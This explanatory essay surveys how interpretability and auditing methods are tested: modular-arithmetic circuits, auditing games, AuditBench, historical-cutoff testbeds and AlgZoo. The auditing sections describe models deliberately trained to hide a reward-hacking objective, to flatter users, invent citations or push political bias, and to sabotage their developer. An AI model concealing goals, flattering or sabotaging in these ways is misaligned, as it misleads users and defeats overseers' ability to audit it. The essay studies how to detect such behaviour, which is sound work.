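Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that changing the network's design could change its method. They called the procedure above the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how information moves between positions in the input. The researchers disabled this multiplication in some networks and trained them on the same task with 59 instead of 113.

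These networks found the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that gives the sum, 6. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza because it works inside the circle, where each answer corresponds to a pair of slices. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. The network compensated by using several circles. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. Some other networks used neither method and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

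Researchers have since revised this account several times. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained a step of the Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had checked only by trying every input. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. With this theorem, we can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows down the possible answers, and only the correct answer fits every frequency.

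In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. They found that both networks arranged the inputs in nearly the same disc, and concluded that the Clock as originally described is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. In a network with a different design, they found a doughnut-shaped arrangement that nobody had identified before.

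The designers of these tests knew the correct output for every possible input, but almost three years later researchers were still arguing about how many algorithms the networks had learned. An answer key that describes how a network solves a task can therefore itself be a research result, and it may be wrong. Anyone who had used the 2023 descriptions as a key might have marked a better explanation as incorrect.

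Multiplication is another example of structure that was hard to see in the wrong terms. An earlier study reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed such a network using waves suited to multiplication instead of addition. If the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

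Once researchers have described a surprise, others can look for it elsewhere. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found signs of a similar method in large language models but could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers.

### Auditing games

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an auditing game with dogs, cats and rifles in which the auditor could not look at any of the altered network's mistakes. Olah's team wanted tools that would find problems reliably, not just by luck.

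By 2025 researchers were playing such games with language models. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score a model. Four teams of auditors tried to find out what the objective was, and three succeeded.

People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can. A single agent found the planted objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%.

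*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent is told that the model has a planted behaviour, but not which one. It questions the model, sometimes with the help of other tools, and then makes ten guesses. Another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

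Agents that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by prompting the model with many text fragments and showing the agent the model's continuations. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall but helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful audits from one to eight out of 16.

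These rules do not penalize nine wrong guesses, and they give no credit for correctly identifying an oddity other than the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could find a real problem and still fail, because they did not remove quirks that the original model already had.

The design of the tools may narrow the search further. A language model checked whether the sparse autoencoder features active at each word had a common theme, and the tool discarded words where they did not. Sheshadri and colleagues set the strictness of this filter by testing how well the remaining features pointed to planted behaviours. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it might also remove features for an unnamed concept because they seem to have no common theme.

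Sheshadri and colleagues found one behaviour they had not planted. After the first round of audits, they had a language model search 11,060 transcripts for unplanted behaviours. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the model under investigation finished its answer and then made up the user's next message. Nearly all these cases involved models trained with the same method to hide their behaviour. By mistake, an average of 11.2% of the examples in that method's training data had the model imitate text that came from a user.

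A planted testbed had therefore surprised its designers, and the auditing agents had received no credit for recording the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses flagged for this behaviour fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms. The correction made the benchmark fairer, but it also removed the only confirmed behaviour that nobody had meant to plant. The search had also flagged other unplanted behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce them.

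In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a smaller test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but the auditors still succeeded by giving answers that matched what the designers already knew.

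Similar tools have found unexpected behaviour in models that have no answer key. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the agents it used to examine the model found that two copies, left to talk to each other for long enough, very often began to express spiritual bliss. As with AlphaZero, nobody could say what share of the model's unexpected behaviours this was.

### Side effects of planting

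Training a model to show one behaviour can damage others. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed 11 earlier projects that planted behaviours in language models. All measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported how the training affected ordinary conversation.

Wang and colleagues tested some of the released models and found substantial damage. Models in one set had learned to use a hidden rule to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. When asked to explain a decision, one of these models gave no reason. In another set, two models showed the same planted quirk, about baking cakes, equally often, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself.

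These side effects may change a test's results even when they are not on the key. The logit lens, a common tool, shows which words a model's intermediate activations already favour. Across 19 models, it recovered the planted quirk better from those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The training method affects both knowledge and recovery, so this does not prove that the damage itself hides the quirk. But a tool could fail because the designers had damaged the model, and the designers might wrongly conclude that the tool was bad at finding planted content.

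Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then averaging the model's weights with those of the original. This preserves more of the model's normal abilities and leaves fewer accidental changes to discover.

### Whether reported surprises are a fair sample

All these surprises can be put into words. "Mine", "yours" and "flipped" are everyday words, and mathematicians already knew about trigonometric identities, remainders and discrete logarithms. These examples don't show that people will be able to describe whatever a network learns, because researchers can explain only the surprises they manage to understand. If nobody had tried the right waves on the multiplication network, it might still seem to have no clear structure.

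The studies do leave some things unexplained. Nobody in the original Othello work identified the shortcut the model seems to use late in the game, and how large language models carry out the step of combining two numbers was still unclear in 2025. Both may have ordinary explanations, as the pattern in multiplication did, but gaps like these are where an unfamiliar concept would be most likely to go unreported.

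The choice of tasks adds to the bias. Researchers prefer tasks where they can calculate the right answer, so they often choose ones that people already understand well. Mathematicians had studied modular arithmetic for centuries before anyone trained a network to do it. A network that predicts disease from blood samples is less likely to arrive at a solution that is already in textbooks.

Even a correct description may reflect what people find familiar. In their Othello paper, Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could describe the neuron as representing distance in a complicated way, or as representing squared distance, the quantity Newton's law uses, in a simple way.

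The objection is weaker for modular addition, because the researchers accounted for nearly everything the network needed for its task. Removing all but the five main frequencies did not hurt the network's performance, so little that mattered to the task could have been hidden in the rest. Researchers might still find a better description of what the network does with those five frequencies, as they have several times already.

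Some of the surprises were concepts that had no name. Nobody had described the Pizza method before Zhong and colleagues found it, and McCracken and colleagues had to define a new term, "approximate coset", for the groups of possible answers that the neurons pick out. Anyone who knows some trigonometry and modular arithmetic can learn both concepts. A testbed can therefore lead people to an unnamed concept, but none of these testbeds has produced a clear example of an alien one, and small networks trained on tasks that people invented are an unlikely place to find one.

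Designers know everything about a compiled model in advance, but once training begins they can be wrong about how the model stores the planted content and what else it learns. New content can even surprise them if they overlook something in the training data, as the invented user messages showed. But a surprising finding may still be expressible in existing concepts. Researchers understood Othello-GPT's board without a new concept, by trying "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

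## Measuring discovery without a list of expected answers

The answer key of a planted testbed cannot list a concept its designers never thought of. Researchers can work around this by choosing a concept they know but the analyst does not, so that finding it is a discovery for the analyst. They can also do without a key and score a finding by what someone can do with it.

### Keeping a concept from the analyst

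People who study a model more capable than themselves may lack some of its concepts. Test designers can imitate this gap with an AI analyst trained on text that leaves out a concept the designers know. Suppose the analyst's training text ends in 1930, and the model it studies has a feature that is active on texts about computer software. The designers show the analyst some of these texts and ask it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The analyst might describe the feature as "written orders for a calculating engine", and it would pass if its predictions were right.

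This works only if the analyst really lacks the concept. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern language model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on English text from before 1931. Some later knowledge still got in, including facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books with modern introductions are one possible source. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for leaks that uses questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that there was none, because the model may have been trained on text about the event and be unable to recall it.

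Designers could instead start with an ordinary model and remove the concept. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a known result, along with the knowledge that directly supports it, and then asking the model to derive the result again. If the removal is incomplete, the model may remember the answer instead of deriving it.

An analyst may also fail because it is weak rather than because it lacks the concept. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design, on text from the web. If the twin understood the software feature and talkie did not, talkie might have failed because it lacked the concept. But talkie also learned from worse data, because software transcribed its old books from scans. In one experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

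A test of this kind would measure whether a method can lead an analyst to a concept the analyst lacks. But people would already have the concept, and a reader from 1930 already knows about machines and written instructions. Success would give some reason to think the method could find unnamed concepts close to familiar ones, but little reason to think it could find alien concepts.

### Discoveries that science made later

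Researchers can also use past discoveries as an answer key. They train a model on data from before a discovery, then check whether inspecting the model could have led them to the discovery early.

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, did this for thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. They trained a vector for each word on the abstracts of scientific papers, using 18 cutoff years from 2001 to 2018. For each cutoff, they picked the 50 materials whose vectors were closest to "thermoelectric" among those that nobody had yet described as one. Within five years, these materials were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to have been studied as thermoelectrics. They were three times as likely when compared only with materials that have a band gap, an electronic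 property that most thermoelectrics need. One compound in the top five for 2009, which other scientists first reported as a thermoelectric in 2012, turned out to be among the best thermoelectrics known.

Two others in that top five contained toxic or expensive elements, and nobody had studied them by 2019. They might be bad predictions, or discoveries nobody had made yet. *Hakken* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with testing on past data, where researchers can count the later discoveries that a method predicted or missed but cannot reliably count its false alarms.

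The search for thermoelectrics also started from an existing word, so it found new examples of a familiar concept. A test for unnamed concepts needs a discovery that introduced a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the step from Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, to Newton, who explained them by a force. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that ignored distance altogether. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

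In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that the result depends on how researchers train the model. They represented positions as continuous numbers rather than thousands of unrelated bins, and varied how many past positions the model could see. They used linear probes to look for Newton's force and for the measurements that define an ellipse. In the table, 1 means a probe recovered the quantity perfectly.

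| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The model that saw 100 positions made better predictions but represented force less precisely. If an analyst inspected it and reported only ellipses, the report would count as a failure under the historical answer key, even though the model held only a rough version of Newton's concept. Designers therefore need separate evidence that the model learned the later concept. Liu and colleagues could look for force only because Newton had already named it, so a real test of discovery would use an analyst who had never heard of it.

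Leaked answers can spoil these tests too. *When gene summaries reveal the answers* (2026) examines predictions of gene functions that scientists recorded after February 2025. Adding automatically generated summaries from October 2026 raised the score from 0.800 to 0.861, where 0.5 is chance, but those summaries already included later findings. The advantage disappeared with text from 2023. Leaks are harder to detect in forecasts of whether cancer trials will run to completion. A common safeguard is to check that a model does equally well on the newest trials. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), the models passed this check, which suggested that they had not memorised the trials, but every model could name most of the trials from their registry numbers, including the newest.

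*The Einstein Test* proposes that developers first submit the design of their AI system, and that a committee then choose a historical breakthrough and supply only the knowledge available before it. This order would stop developers from preparing for a particular discovery. The proposal tests whether a system can make the discovery itself, but the same precaution could be used when testing methods for inspecting models. People made every breakthrough the committee could choose without inspecting a model, so even a perfect score would not show whether a method can find concepts that people would never have reached on their own.

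### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

A good explanation should predict something its author has not yet seen, and *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) scores AI agents this way. Each agent explores a simulated world with unusual physics, such as an extra dimension or a hidden kind of particle. It places test particles, watches how they move, and proposes a law. The score depends on how well this law predicts the paths of other particles, so an agent can succeed without using the words "extra dimension".

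Researchers can test explanations of a model in a similar way, by predicting which new inputs will activate a direction or what will happen when they remove it. But they have to choose the predictions carefully. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) discusses a simplified description of a physical system in which every possible state is represented as zero. The description predicts its own future perfectly, because that future is always zero. It passed a standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. It failed every time on a second test, which checked whether it preserved measurements chosen beforehand.

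Interventions can expose a similar weakness in labels for sparse autoencoder features. The same researchers selected features that were unusually active just before a particular word, then removed each one and checked whether the language model became worse at predicting that word specifically. This happened for 45% of the selected features, compared with 0.5% of equally active features tested on the same words. The labels therefore carried information, but most failed this stricter test. Some of those labels may still be right, since other parts of a model can compensate for a missing feature.

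These tests can support an explanation without showing how much it leaves out. A feature might affect one word exactly as predicted while the rest of the model remains unexplained.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, is an attempt to measure how complete an explanation is. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC again treats an explanation as an estimate, here of a network's accuracy, derived from the network's structure instead of from random examples. If a network chooses among ten positions, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights, which would count as a very poor explanation.

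One of the smallest networks has ten parameters and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network should choose x₁ if x₀ is larger, and x₀ otherwise. Its choice depends on whether this quantity is positive or negative:

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

Both a₀ and a₁ are positive, and they take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four regions, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to prove that the network always chooses correctly. In the other two regions, a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This tilts the network's dividing line about 1/4,096 of a radian from the correct one in each region. The test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate should be the total tilt, about 1/2,048 of a radian, divided by the 2π radians in a full circle, or about one in 13,000.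 This is very close to the measured rate.

One of the two ways ARC scores such estimates is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. Here the explanation's estimate has much lower error, because sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

The second score, surprise accounting, counts the bits of unexplained coincidence that the explanation relies on. A yes-or-no fact about the weights counts as one bit. The explanation uses the signs of all ten parameters, the sizes of four of them and four comparisons between a₀ and a₁, which makes 18 bits. It also uses two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), which add 11 bits each and bring the total to 40. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of selection that training applied to its weights, and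 judges that 40 is plausibly low enough.

This standard soon becomes hard to meet. ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, but they don't yet understand a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One approximately tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last, and others compare the latest number with the largest of a set that leaves out one earlier number. The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the original. But most of the other neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not use what they had learned to estimate the original's accuracy well. To be as accurate as a test on 10,000 random examples, an estimate would typically have to be within about 0.2 percentage points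 of the true figure.

The five neurons would count as a success in many interpretability studies. ARC's standard shows that something is still missing, even though nobody can say what it is. An answer key cannot do this, so the approach is promising for detecting unnamed concepts. But the missing part may be many small approximation errors instead of a concept. The score also covers only accuracy, so a concept that doesn't affect whether the network is right could go undetected. And people may learn nothing from a good estimate, since ARC calls its broader approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

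### Teaching a second learner

If a finding contains knowledge, learning it should help someone else. Schut and colleagues kept only the AlphaZero chess concepts that could be taught to a student, but findings from any model could be scored by how much a student who learns them improves on new cases.

As in their study, a second student should learn from random examples, because practice of any kind may help. Suppose, with invented figures, that both students begin at 20% on every kind of position and finish with these scores:

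| Examples used in teaching | Score on the concept's positions | Score on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the concept | 60% | 45% |
| Random examples | 35% | 38% |

The student taught with the concept examples led by 25 points on the concept's own positions and by 7 points on random ones. The 7-point lead suggests that these examples were better teaching material in general, which leaves about 18 points attributable to the concept itself.

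The result also depends on which model is learning the concept. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in a prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro followed the concept quite well, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B did far worse with the examples than with a new word trained for the concept. A model's failure to learn a concept may therefore reflect the model's ability more than the concept itself.

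Luck can also make a model appear to know something it doesn't. Models trained only on text from before 1931 had never read about digital computers, yet some solved simple programming problems after seeing a few example programs. One wrote a program to decode a cipher by copying the encoding program and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood inverse functions, and it might. But they counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was right, and a model could make a one-character change by chance.

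An AI student may also learn something people cannot. The word "lack" made two language models give shorter answers, but it would not have this effect on a person. AI students are useful for screening thousands of candidate concepts cheaply, but for microscope AI, people must pass the final test.

### Success without understanding

Prediction and teaching can both succeed when nobody understands why. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Mayan calendars and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator. Both predicted the positions of planets, but their makers knew nothing of gravity. A student could likewise learn to choose AlphaZero's moves without knowing what they achieve.

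Researchers can test explanations and learners on tasks unlike those the learners have practised. Vafa and colleagues did this with models trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They retrained the models to report the whole board, and found that the reported board was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so checking legal moves alone would not have revealed the errors. Probes may still find the full board in such a model, because they also detect information the model doesn't use.

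Another reply is to penalise long explanations. A table of a network's answers to every possible input would predict its behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Surprise accounting guards against this by counting the bits an explanation uses. The researchers could check all six regions of the ten-parameter network one by one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking every region of a much deeper network would take more bits than its weights contain.

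These precautions cannot guarantee understanding, but discovery may not always require it. Someone who learned from a model that eclipses recur in cycles would have gained knowledge they could reuse, even without a theory of gravity. Scientists have also made progress with explanations they later abandoned. Maxwell first developed his theory of electromagnetism using imaginary mechanical vortices, and physicists kept the equations after discarding the vortices.

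People might not recognise an AI system's discovery if it were made in a form of mathematics they could not follow. Shalyt and colleagues suggest looking at how much the discovery compresses or simplifies the system's predictions. This would show that the system had found something valuable, though people would still have to learn it.

### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many fish in a second catch are marked. Researchers could use the same method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many structures they have missed in a model.

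Suppose two teams inspect the same model independently. One finds 12 structures and the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16. The second team found six of the first team's 12, or half, so it probably found about half of everything. Since it found ten, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

and about four structures remain. With numbers this small, the estimate has a standard error of about three even if the method's assumptions hold.

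The most important assumption is that one team finding a structure does not make the other team more likely to find it. Teams that share a vocabulary will violate this assumption, because both will tend to notice structures that have familiar names. Their lists will then overlap too much, making the estimate too low.

Suppose the model contains 40 structures, of which 20 have familiar names and 20 have none. If the teams can recognise only the named ones, they could still produce lists of 12 and 10 with six in common. The estimate would again be 20, which is right for the named structures, but 24 structures would remain undiscovered instead of four. More teams with the same vocabulary would not help, because they would eventually find all 20 named structures and the estimated number left to discover would fall to zero.

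The estimate improves only slightly if the teams sometimes recognise an unnamed structure. If each team had a one in ten chance of finding any given unnamed structure, they would find 14 and 12 structures on average, with about 6.2 in common. The estimate would rise to about 27, well short of the actual 40.

Teams with different methods would be less likely to miss the same structures. One could label features in words, for instance, while another taught concepts through examples. But a small overlap can also make the estimate too high. If each team reported four extra structures that did not exist, their lists of 16 and 14 would still share only six, and the estimate would rise to 37. Two teams might also describe the same structure so differently that nobody noticed the match. They would do better to compare structures by which inputs activate them and what happens when they are removed,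 since an unnamed structure may have a different makeshift name on each list.
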